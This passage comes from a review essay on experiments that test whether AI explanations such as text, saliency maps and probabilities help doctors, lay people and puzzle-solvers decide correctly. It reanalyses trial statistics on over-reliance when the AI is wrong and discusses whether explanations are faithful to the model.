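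Kayser and colleagues compared many pairs of conditions, so some differences could look significant by chance. Among 20 comparisons with no real difference, on average one will have a p-value below 0.05. They therefore repeated the analysis with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter limit as the number of comparisons grows. With ten comparisons, if only one p-value is low, it has to be 0.005 or less to count as significant. The combination's gain with insightful explanations remained significant after the correction, but some of the other effects did not. The drops under wrong advice are less certain than the combination's gains over text and over no explanation, because their uncorrected p-values were reported only as below 0.05, while those for the gains were below 0.005.

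Participants ranked four conditions from 1 (best) to 4, and text averaged 1.85, the combination 2.05, no explanation 2.98 and maps 3.11. They also judged the AI with maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the classifier was the same. Maps had one advantage over text. When participants rightly rejected the AI's finding, they rated maps, but not text, as more useful the less correct they were, presumably because a hot spot in an implausible place helped them notice the error.

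Explanations also took time. The average decision took 36.0 seconds with no explanation, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both.

### Moles and the general public

Xu and colleagues gave each of their 623 lay participants a short lesson on recognising melanoma and then twelve photographs, drawn from a pool of 82. Half of the pool showed melanomas, and half showed light skin. For each participant, the AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Participants judged every photograph twice, with and without the AI. Their average accuracy was 69.7% without it and 75.8% with it.

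| Kind of help | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The changes are in percentage points. The more a kind of help raised accuracy when the AI was right, the more it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. This pattern is what we would expect if text made people follow the AI more often without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. A person who always followed the AI would have been right 83.3% of the time, more than any group's average. So in this trial, any help that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, regardless of what information it gave about the mole.

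Wrong advice was not more persuasive than right advice, even though the losses look larger than the gains. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, makes the point about losses and gains in an interview quoted in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. People working alone were right about 70% of the time, so good advice could correct at most 30 answers in 100, whereas bad advice could spoil 70. The figures translate as follows if the photographs that the AI got wrong were about as hard for people as the others.

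| Kind of help | Wrong answers corrected when the AI was right | Right answers spoiled when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with confidence | 8.6 / 30.3 = 28% | 14.6 / 69.7 = 21% |
| Text | 13.4 / 30.3 = 44% | 21.1 / 69.7 = 30% |

People gave up their own answer more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong, with both kinds of help. Text raised both rates by roughly half. These are net figures, because a few people will have switched in the opposite direction.

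Poor text explanations also persuaded people. Among explanations that dermatologists rated low quality, text for a correct prediction raised accuracy by 11.7 points more than a saliency map and by 9.2 points more than similar images. Zewe adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy, so low confidence was a less reliable sign of a mistake.

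The AI mostly helped people avoid mistaking harmless moles for melanomas. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11.1 points across all four kinds of help. Overall accuracy rose by 6.1 points, and half of the photographs showed melanomas, so accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about 1 point.

The differences between the four kinds of help are less certain than they appear in the table. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between them in final accuracy, but a wrong prediction reduced performance significantly more with text than with a prediction alone (p = 0.035). That comparison uses about 310 judgements per group, from about 156 people who each saw two wrong predictions.

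The figures so far come from the December 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the published results for lay people, which match the preprint's. They gained 13.4 points with text when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they lost 21.1 points with text and 14.6 with the prediction alone.

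### The accuracy at which text starts to help

Whether text or a plain prediction is better for lay people depends on how often the AI is right. Let a be the share of images that it classifies correctly. The average change in a person's accuracy, in points, is then

with text: 13.4a − 21.1(1 − a)

with the prediction and its confidence: 8.6a − 14.6(1 − a)

The two are equal when 4.8a = 6.5(1 − a), which gives a = 6.5 / 11.3 = 57.5%. Text is better above this accuracy and worse below it.

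| AI accuracy | Text | Prediction with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.9 | −3.0 |
| 60% | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 70% | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| 83.3% (as in the trial) | +7.7 | +4.7 |
| 90% | +10.0 | +6.3 |

The same formulas imply that consulting the AI helps people on average when its accuracy is above 61.2% with text explanations, or above 62.9% with the plain prediction. On these figures, text explanations do worse than the plain prediction only when the AI is so inaccurate that people would do better without it.

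The calculation assumes that the gain from each right prediction and the loss from each wrong one don't depend on the AI's overall accuracy. But they may, because people who repeatedly catch an AI making mistakes will probably follow it less, and an AI with 60% accuracy would make nearly five mistakes in twelve photographs instead of two. The result is also sensitive to small errors in the data. If text's extra loss under wrong advice were 9.5 points instead of 6.5, the break-even accuracy would be 66%.

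This calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, although missing a melanoma is usually worse than worrying about a harmless mole. If each answer spoiled by wrong advice counts k times as much as an answer corrected by right advice, the condition becomes 4.8a = 6.5k(1 − a), and the break-even accuracy rises to 73% for k = 2 and 80% for k = 3. At the accuracy used in the trial, text would lose its advantage once k exceeded about 3.7. People would have to choose k themselves, because it depends on how they value the two outcomes.

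Developers can't assume that an AI system is accurate enough. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Lynch (2026) tested two leading general models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in October 2026 on 200 skin lesions with biopsy results. General models like these are the best able to write fluent reasons, but they named the right diagnosis for 84 and 85 of the lesions, or 42%. A convolutional network from 2015, retrained on skin images, correctly diagnosed 125. The models had to choose between six diagnoses, and clinicians had found every lesion worrying enough to remove, so the 42% can't be compared directly with a break-even figure for a two-way choice. But both general models made the kind of error that matters most, identifying a melanoma on an ear as a harmless warty growth and saying that the patient could be discharged.

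### Primary care physicians

The second experiment by Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. The physicians saw twelve photographs of skin diseases, with no patient history, and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI chose among 34 diseases and was correct about 79% of the time.

Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. With it, their accuracy rose by an average of 21.5 percentage points. Accuracy rose most with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least with text (17.7 points). The difference of 8.1 points was not significant (p = 0.268; 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of text). DHInsights reports the same two gains for the published version, and also that the difference was not significant. Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with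 only a prediction, which is true of the averages but may be due to chance.

Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of help they received. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's mistakes and that their training works as a "cognitive firewall". But their accuracy may have changed little because it was already low on these cases. If physicians were right about 11.5% of the time on the cases the AI got wrong, wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points, whereas lay people's could fall by about 70 points. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's would also count as unaffected, because both are wrong. A better measure would be how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

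Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. Deferential participants were more common among students than among physicians (p = 0.037), and less common among people with more knowledge of skin disease.

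This is better evidence for the value of expertise, but the definition of deference is flawed because it includes people who ignored the AI and didn't know the answer. This flaw also affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate before seeing any advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). Less skilled people are more likely to get two particular photographs wrong with or without an AI, so the definition would produce some of this gap.

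Text did improve the correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, which was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI. When the AI was wrong, the correlation was also higher with text than with other kinds of help. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians distrust text from language models and therefore think harder about it. They call the higher correlation better calibration, but physicians could be more confident when they were more often right and still be far too confident throughout. Only about 38 physicians received text, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

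### Who judges first

In both experiments, half of the participants judged each image alone and then again with the AI's output. The other half saw the output from the start and then reconsidered their answer after the output had disappeared. Accuracy at the second judgement was almost the same for both orders. The estimated difference was +0.5 points for lay people (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6) and −2.0 points for physicians (−9.1 to 5.0). Either difference could be due to chance.

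The preprint's abstract nevertheless states that showing the AI's suggestions first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The main evidence for this in the results is a higher share of deferential participants. Among lay people, the share rose by an average of 8.4 points, which was not significant once the researchers allowed for other differences. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19.0 points, in the group that received text. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight groups of about 19 each, so this rise amounts to about four people.

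According to the published abstract, listed by Stanford University, showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. The lead author, Orson Xu, states the result more firmly in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, describing the deference of physicians who saw text first as "particularly strong".

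Asking people to commit to an answer first may still be sensible, since it didn't measurably reduce final accuracy and it records what they thought independently. Zewe describes a variation that the trial didn't test, in which the user gives a diagnosis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

### Text linked to marked regions

The trials by Kayser and Xu presented text either without a map or beside a map produced by a separate method. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested text and maps that were more closely linked. They wanted to fill what they call the "interpretability gap" of saliency maps, which show where the AI found evidence but not what that evidence was.

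The system checks images for a list of characteristics of melanomas and moles, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion. Fourteen dermatologists had marked these characteristics on 3,611 images for training. If the system detects at least two melanoma characteristics, it diagnoses melanoma. Its explanation names the characteristics it detected and outlines where it found each one, so a reader can check them one at a time.

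The trial had 116 clinicians and three phases, always in the same order.

| Help | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.2% |
| AI's diagnosis | 72.3% |
| AI's diagnosis with explanation | 73.2% |

The accuracy figures give equal weight to melanomas and moles. The AI's diagnosis alone raised clinicians' accuracy significantly, but adding the explanation did not raise it significantly further (p = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse, and 30 did the same. However, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% with the explanation, and their trust in the AI's diagnoses rose by 18%.

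The explanations increased clinicians' trust but not accuracy. Clinicians agreed with the AI in 77.1% of cases without explanations and 79.5% with them, a small but statistically significant increase. When the AI was wrong, they agreed with it in 63.0% of cases without explanations and 67.9% with them. That increase could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −1.2 to +10.9 points), but it is in the same direction as the over-reliance that Kayser and colleagues observed.

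In the last phase, the clinicians could also see whether the AI was confident or uncertain. Their average trust was almost the same for confident predictions (6.95) and uncertain ones (6.96). Because this phase added the confidence display as well as changing the explanation, the display may have contributed to the changes from the previous phase.

A later trial found higher accuracy with explanations. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images with an improved version of the system while eye-tracking equipment recorded where they looked. Their accuracy averaged 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation (p = 0.013). The gain of 2.8 points is roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists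 did better with the explanation, 20 did worse, and 22 did the same.

The order of the two rounds weakens this result. All the dermatologists first diagnosed the images with the AI's prediction, then diagnosed the same images again with the explanation, so some may have improved because they had a second look. A control group that saw the plain prediction twice would have shown how much of the gain came from the explanation.

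Eye tracking showed that dermatologists made more fixations, brief pauses of the eye on one spot, when they disagreed with the AI or the lesion was complex. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as a sign of greater mental effort. If so, disagreement made the dermatologists look harder, as a doctor should before overruling an AI or deferring to it. But the disagreements may also have been over harder images, which could explain the extra fixations.

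### What could reconcile the results

The trials differ in who took part, how accurate the AI was and which conditions were compared, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

| Trial | Participants | AI accuracy | Effect of adding text on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and students | 70% | No significant difference overall |
| Xu and colleagues, first experiment | 623 lay people | 83% | +2.9 points, not significant |
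| Xu and colleagues, second experiment | 153 physicians | About 79% | −8.1 points, not significant |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 clinicians | 81% on test images | +0.9 points, not significant (text with regions) |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | 76 dermatologists | 77% to 87% on test images | +2.8 points, significant (text with regions) |

The AI's accuracy explains part of the pattern. If text mainly makes people follow the AI more, it will raise average accuracy when the AI is much better than they are, and make little difference when it is only slightly better. In the formulas for lay people, text's advantage over a plain prediction shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.4 when the AI's accuracy falls from 83.3% to 70%. The trial by Kayser and colleagues, with 85 participants, could easily have missed an effect that small, so its null result is compatible with the gain among lay people.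 Accuracy can also affect who benefits. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which an AI with 84% accuracy narrowed the gap between physicians' results on light and dark skin, while one with 47% accuracy widened it.

Xu and colleagues favour expertise as the reason explanations affect people differently. An expert can check a phrase such as "irregular border" against the image and against an opinion they have already formed. For a beginner, Orson Xu says in Columbia DBMI's account, the explanation "may become part of the evidence". The medical students' results support this view. So does a weak correlation (0.2) in the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, in which clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a special magnifier) gained more from explanations. The clinicians who did best with the prediction alone, and whose scores then fell most when explanations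 were added, rarely practised dermoscopy. Some of that fall may be chance, since a group that scores unusually well once tends to score lower the next time.

But training doesn't remove the problem. The participants in the X-ray trial had learned to read X-rays and still accepted more wrong findings when the findings came with text. Their expertise falls between that of lay people and specialists, so the trials are consistent with a gradual effect of expertise, but no trial gave the same task to lay people, general physicians and specialists.

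Linking text to regions of an image may help because it gives the reader something definite to check. For example, "black dots at the edge" is easier to test when the supposed dots are outlined. The best support comes from the X-ray trial, where adding a map to the text removed the extra harm from wrong advice. However, the map covered the finding as a whole and did not show which word referred to which place. The later trial by Chanda and colleagues linked text to regions more closely, and accuracy rose, but no group received the text without the outlines. To isolate the effect of the link, a trial would have to give two groups the same words and regions, with the words matched to their regions for one group and presented separately for the other.

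Whether people judge an image before seeing the AI's advice could also matter, but the evidence is too weak for this to explain much. In the X-ray trial, participants saw the advice and the X-ray together, so they couldn't commit to an answer first. This may have increased their reliance on the AI, but all four kinds of help were presented this way, so the timing alone can't explain why text did worse than maps when the AI was wrong.

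### Why a useful explanation need not be faithful

None of these trials tests whether the explanations are faithful. They measure what people do after reading a text, which depends on its words and not on the process that produced them. If one classifier relies on the border and another on the ruler, but both come with the text "irregular border", participants will make the same decisions with either, so counting correct decisions cannot distinguish the two classifiers.

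In the skin trial, GPT-4V's text helped lay people when the label was right and strengthened the link between physicians' confidence and accuracy. GPT-4V received only the label from the classifier, so these benefits must have come from what it wrote about the photographs and from the persuasiveness of a written reason.

The expert ratings don't show whether the explanations reflect how the classifier reached its predictions, because the radiologists and dermatologists compared the text with the image, not with the classifier. The term "insightful" in the X-ray trial can also mislead, because it means that an explanation is as correct as the AI's advice, not that it shows how the AI reached that advice.

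The 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues includes a faithfulness test that did not involve clinicians. The researchers scrambled the pixels that Grad-CAM had marked as important and measured how much the system's output changed. This tests whether the marked regions mattered, but not whether the system responded to the property named in the text. There is more reason to think this system's text is faithful than GPT-4V's, because the system derives its diagnosis from the characteristics it lists. But this design is a kind of concept bottleneck, and a score named "black dots" may depend on something else in the image. For the 2025 version, the researchers added an output layer for the diagnosis and trained it partly on images without marked characteristics. This improved the diagnoses but may have made them depend less on the listed characteristics.

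To test whether faithful explanations help people, researchers would first have to intervene on the classifier to establish which features it relies on. They would then need two sets of explanations for the same predictions, equally true of the images and equally convincing, with only one set naming those features. Participants would read one set and then judge new images, including some on which the classifier's shortcut fails, such as a harmless mole photographed beside a ruler. If faithful explanations are useful, participants who had read that the classifier relies on rulers should be better at rejecting its diagnosis of that mole.

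## Experiments and interviews outside medicine

Outside medicine, researchers can choose tasks that have one undisputed answer and need no special training. This makes it easier to recruit people and to compare several kinds of help in one experiment. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities, heat maps and text on visual puzzles, then probabilities and text on verbal puzzles.

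### Visual puzzles and word puzzles

Each visual puzzle was a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing. Solvers had to work out the grid's rule and pick the missing panel from eight options. One hundred university students, in five groups of 20, each attempted ten hard puzzles. One group worked without AI. The other four saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a heat map, a text explanation or the probabilities of all eight options. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four.

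Cohen and colleagues measured how often people followed the AI when it was right (agreement) and how often they found the right answer when it was wrong (recovery). With six right predictions out of ten, these two rates determine accuracy:

accuracy = 0.6 × agreement + 0.4 × recovery

Overall accuracy works out to 0.6 × 84.2% + 0.4 × 16.2% = 57.0% with text and 0.6 × 75.8% + 0.4 × 37.5% = 60.5% with probabilities. These are similar because people shown text followed more of the AI's correct advice but recovered from fewer of its mistakes than people shown probabilities. Accuracy was 53.5% for people shown only the AI's answer, 55.0% for those shown a heat map, and 24.6% for those without AI.

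Each group faced only 80 wrong predictions. The group given text recovered from 13 of them, and the group given probabilities recovered from 30. The difference in recovery across the kinds of help was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and accuracy did not differ significantly either.

The comparison is also flawed because the text group saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model, while the probability and heat-map groups saw answers from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles. The groups also may not have seen the same puzzles, because the researchers chose ten for each group to get six right answers and four wrong ones. With only four wrong answers per group, one unusually easy puzzle could have shifted the recovery rate considerably. Apart from any effect on caution, the probabilities may have helped by showing the AI's second and third choices, which people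 could consider if they doubted the first.

Cohen and colleagues drew stronger conclusions in an earlier version of the paper. They wrote in its abstract that text substantially suppressed recovery and that probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and recovery than explanations did. Their tests covered six groups, apparently including the people without AI and an automatic policy they calculated afterwards. Those two groups could therefore have produced a significant result without any difference between text and probabilities. They also reported the same test statistic, 50.55, for both recovery and accuracy, which is hardly possible for two different measures. In the revised version, they say only that probabilities had the highest recovery and accuracy in this sample.

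The automatic policy is a promising use of probabilities. It accepted the AI's answer if the top option led the second by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This would have given 69.5% accuracy, more than the AI (60%) or any group of people. The figure is based on the answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities, so the policy still needs to be tested with new participants.

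A smaller study separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of the explanation. Twenty-seven students first solved a puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a text or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations made people more confident in their answers without making the answers more accurate, though these averages combine text and heat maps.

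The result was quite different for word puzzles. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The AI, ChatGPT-5, again answered six out of ten questions correctly.

| Help in addition to the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
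| Text written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Text written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the AI's text improved both agreement and recovery. Each group gave 200 answers, so a gain of 24 points over the AI's answer alone is hard to attribute to chance. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers can easily check a written argument against a written question, while they have to translate text about a grid of shapes back into a spatial layout. If so, an explanation such as "irregular border" may fall in between, since it is a verbal claim that a reader can check with one look.

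But the two experiments differed in more than the type of puzzle. ChatGPT-5 is a newer model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it was instructed to comment briefly on each of the four options, not only the one it chose. Comments on the rejected options may have helped readers notice that another answer was better. DCNet also calculated its probabilities with softmax, while ChatGPT-5 wrote its own as text, and these were often very high even when its answer was wrong. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't show which of these differences mattered.

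Text can also increase reliance without improving accuracy in tasks without images. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to use tables of facts to predict a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. People followed the AI more often when its prediction came with neutrally worded text than when they saw the prediction alone, but their accuracy did not change significantly. The extra reliance came largely from cases where the AI was wrong. More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further.

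### When the text is wrong

In these experiments, the main danger was a wrong answer with convincing reasons, but a system can also give wrong reasons for a right answer. Morrison and colleagues tested misleading explanations in 2024 by asking people to identify birds with an AI's help. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), explanations that did not fit the picture lowered people's accuracy, especially among non-experts.

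Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, count that experiment among studies of visual explanations, such as example images, and ran a similar one with text. They asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Everyone classified six buildings alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received, then six more alone. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, provided the classifications and the text. The researchers used only correct classifications, so any harm had to come from the text.

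The wrong explanations were hard to spot. They mentioned features visible in the photograph but presented them as signs of a different style from the one the AI had named. A reader who looked for the features would find them and might conclude that the explanation was sound. To notice the error, the reader had to know the styles or click a button that showed a description of each.

| Help with the twelve buildings | Accuracy before | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
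|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| AI's answer and correct text | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and wrong text | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While the AI was available, people who saw wrong text explanations were significantly less accurate than people who saw correct ones (p = 0.021). They rejected the AI's correct answer in 14% of cases, compared with 7.5% for the other group. But they did about as well as people who saw only the AI's answer.

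Spitzer and colleagues' data don't support their other conclusion, that wrong explanations impair people's ability to do the task after the AI is gone. In the last test, the group with correct text scored 9.2 points higher than the group with wrong text, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.085). The group with correct text had already been 6.7 points ahead before anyone saw the AI, so it improved by only 2.5 points more. People with wrong text still improved by 11.2 points, while people without any help got slightly worse.

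There is somewhat better evidence that wrong text had a lasting effect on what people believed about the styles. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for correctness. People who had read wrong text scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for people who had seen only the AI's answer (p = 0.046). People who had read correct text scored 60.0%, which was not significantly different from the score for wrong text. So someone can learn to recognise Art Deco from correctly labelled examples and still pick up false ideas about what makes a building Art Deco. It would take a longer experiment to show whether those ideas eventually lead to mistakes.

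The wrong text did not noticeably reduce trust in the AI, which averaged 47% with wrong text, 49% with correct text and 45% with the AI's answer alone. Users' trust would therefore have been a poor indicator of whether the explanations were wrong.

### Predicting a model from words or maps

Most of these experiments measure whether people get the right answer. *Why do These Match?* (Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues, 2019) instead tests whether explanations help people predict the model's output (simulatability). Its models take two pictures and score how similar they are or, for clothes, how well they go together. Heat maps are often uninformative for this task. If a model matches a gold ring with a gold necklace, the map highlights the necklace, which is the only object in the picture, so the word "golden" is more informative.

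Their method, called SANE, chooses one word for each picture from a fixed list. It adds up three scores for every word, each with its own weight:

score = φ₁ × (how likely the picture is to have the attribute) + φ₂ × (how well the attribute's location matches the saliency map) + φ₃ × (how much the attribute generally affects the model)

The third score is based on how the model's internal numbers respond to the attribute across many pictures. It is the same for every pair, so a word that usually matters to the model can rank highly even for a pair where it matters little.

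Plummer and colleagues tested the words by replacing a picture with similar ones that lacked the chosen attribute and measuring how far the similarity score fell. For clothes, it fell by 11.8%, compared with 6.3% for a randomly chosen attribute. For animals, it fell by 24.1%, compared with 8.5%. The words therefore named attributes that affected the model's score. But choosing words for animals by the third score alone, without considering the particular pair, produced nearly as large a drop, 22.0%.

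They then showed people three pictures and asked which of two the model had judged a better match for the first.

| Explanation | Clothes: correct predictions | Clothes: found it helpful | Animals: correct predictions | Animals: found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | – | 42.0% | – |
| Saliency map | 56.7% | 100% | 53.8% | 87.5% |
| SANE's word | 68.9% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 87.5% |
| Saliency map and SANE's word | 70.0% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 62.5% |

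People predicted both models better with words than with maps, by 12.2 points for clothes and 7.5 for animals. However, only 59 people took part, divided among seven versions of the experiment, and Plummer and colleagues report no significance tests. If each version collected about 80 answers, a gap of up to roughly 15 points could easily arise by chance. For animals, people did 19.3 points better with words than with no explanation, which is more convincing. But people without an explanation did worse than guessing on those questions, perhaps because the model's measure of similarity differed from their own.

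Another comparison suggests that the choice of word mattered. When the explanation was the attribute that the picture was most likely to have, people were right 62.5% of the time for clothes and 53.1% for animals. Such a word describes the picture accurately but is not selected for its effect on the match. Accuracy was 6.4 and 8.2 points higher with SANE's words, though these differences are again within the range of chance. The comparison is useful because it tests a true description of the picture against one chosen for its connection to the model, which the medical trials did not do.

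### Scoring an explanation for someone who can't see the picture

Readers can check "golden" or "irregular border" only if they can see the picture. A blind person who asks a vision-language model about a photograph usually can't, and may have only a confident description. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing two automatic scores beside the explanation.

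The first, visual fidelity, measures whether the explanation is factually correct about the picture, although He and colleagues call this being faithful to the image. GPT-4o breaks the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a clock on the building, and answers each one by examining the picture. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

The second score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives. A program first removes the answers themselves from the explanation. A language model then estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each possible answer:

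contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all possible answers

In one example, a model was asked what time of day a photograph showed. It answered "noon", citing a clock on a building and shadows suggesting that the sun was at its highest point, but the right answer was "afternoon". The model never gave the time on the clock, which would have settled the question. Half of the explanation's visual claims passed the check, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation's support score was 0.98 for "noon", 0.72 for "afternoon" and close to zero for the other options, so contrastiveness was about 0.98 / 1.72 = 0.57. Multiplying visual fidelity by contrastiveness gives 0.29, low enough to cast clear doubt on the answer.

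He and colleagues asked online workers to judge whether a model's answers were right without seeing the pictures. On one set of questions, people's judgements were 11.1 percentage points more accurate when they saw the combined score with the explanation than when they saw the explanation alone. The share of answers they wrongly believed fell by 15.4 points, and the share they wrongly rejected fell by 5.3 points. Random scores didn't produce the same benefit. The researchers excluded "unsure" responses, so some of the gain may come from people declining to judge the harder cases.

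People seem to have treated the score as a general measure of confidence. The results hardly changed when the researchers relabeled the same number, for example as "AI confidence". Calibration probably mattered more than the label. Scores that matched the model's actual accuracy more closely tended to help people more, although this comparison covered only four kinds of score. Every group also saw the explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done as well with only the AI's answer and the score.

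Listing which visual claims had passed the check and which had failed worked slightly better than giving a number for visual fidelity. For contrastiveness, though, the number worked better than a written list of the other answers that the explanation supported.

One objection is that a user could ask GPT-4o the original question instead of having it check the explanation against the picture. He and colleagues partly answer this by showing that two much smaller models could do the checking with similar results. The scores were less reliable on questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. On those questions, GPT-4o's right answers had a lower combined score on average than its wrong ones. He and colleagues attribute this mainly to a strict answer key that marked valid answers as errors. The participants in the experiment were sighted, and the researchers leave testing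 with blind users to future work.

### What users of a bird app want

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings, about what explanations they would like to see. They showed each person three real identifications, one right and two wrong, with four kinds of explanation. The researchers mocked up the explanations because they had no access to Merlin's models.

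| Kind of explanation | What it showed | Praise | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Important regions in red | Intuitive to some, and could reveal a mistake | Too coarse, with no reason why a region mattered |
| Examples | Similar photographs from the training data | Easy to understand and compare | Didn't show which features mattered |
| Concepts | Named features with numerical weights | Resembled how birders identify birds | Features too general, numbers confusing |
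| Prototypes | Boxes linking parts of the bird to similar parts in other photographs | Visual, specific and useful for learning | Cluttered, and sometimes unclear what a box referred to |

Fourteen of the 20 participants chose prototypes as their favourite form of explanation. Concepts, the form closest to a text explanation, were also popular, because people could agree or disagree with each feature separately. But experienced users found phrases such as "long beak" and "white body" too vague and wanted birders' terms, such as "wingbar". Some participants were also put off by the numbers, including one who asked, "Like is 1.7 good?"

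Participants often said the heat maps were "just highlighting the bird", and a box around part of a wing didn't show what was special about that part. Several participants suggested combining the forms of explanation, and Kim and colleagues propose boxes that open to show a short description, such as "white stripes across the folded wing". This resembles the dermatology systems that link each named feature to a marked region.

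Seven participants said they would use explanations to decide whether to trust the AI. Most wanted them for other purposes, and 14 wanted to become better at identifying birds themselves. This makes the experiment on architectural styles more relevant, because people who study the explanations will also study the wrong ones. One participant warned that a convincing explanation of a misidentification would harm people who were trying to learn.

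Participants also wanted advice they could act on. They already helped the app by choosing photographs that showed the bird from the side or increasing the contrast. One criticised heat maps and examples for not helping with this, asking, "Does it make you take a different photo?" An explanation such as "the wing is too dark to show its stripes" would help such a person, even though it reveals little about how the classifier works.

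Two participants who knew something about AI asked whether the list of concepts was faithful, that is, whether the app first recognised those features and then chose a bird, or whether a separate system produced the list afterwards.

### Preference and performance

The experiments disagree about how well people's preferences for explanations predict their performance. Plummer and colleagues found the clearest mismatch. Everyone who saw saliency maps for clothes called them helpful, although their predictions were less accurate than those of people who saw no explanation. People who saw both maps and words made the most accurate predictions for clothes, but only 55.6% found the combination helpful. In Achtibat and colleagues' experiment, participants likewise made better judgements with the explanations they rated least clear. In the chest X-ray trial, clinicians preferred text even though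 it made them more likely to accept wrong findings.

In the puzzle experiments by Cohen and colleagues, however, ratings and performance mostly went together. For visual puzzles, people rated probabilities clearest (4.42 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for text and 3.43 for heat maps), and the probability group was also the most accurate. For word puzzles, people rated the AI's text highest and performed best with it. These results fit poorly with the earlier version of their paper, which described trust, confidence and clarity as poor predictors of performance. Their study of 27 students supports that description better, because confidence rose after the explanation but accuracy did not.

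One reason for the disagreement may be that people rate how easily they can follow an explanation, but an easy explanation helps only if it also contains what they need. Another is that most people in these experiments rated only the one kind of help they received. The bird app users did compare four kinds, but Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the users' favourite would have helped them identify birds or catch the app's mistakes, so their answers are good evidence of what people would want to use but only weak evidence of what would work.

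The experiments were also artificial. Participants were mostly students or online workers who judged a few dozen cases at most, and the researchers usually set the AI's error rate. Regular users can learn over months which explanations to ignore. Some of the Merlin users had already tested the app by imitating bird calls, shortening recordings or removing the location to see whether the answer changed. These tests are informal versions of a counterfactual edit, and someone who does them regularly may learn more about the app than they would from its explanations.

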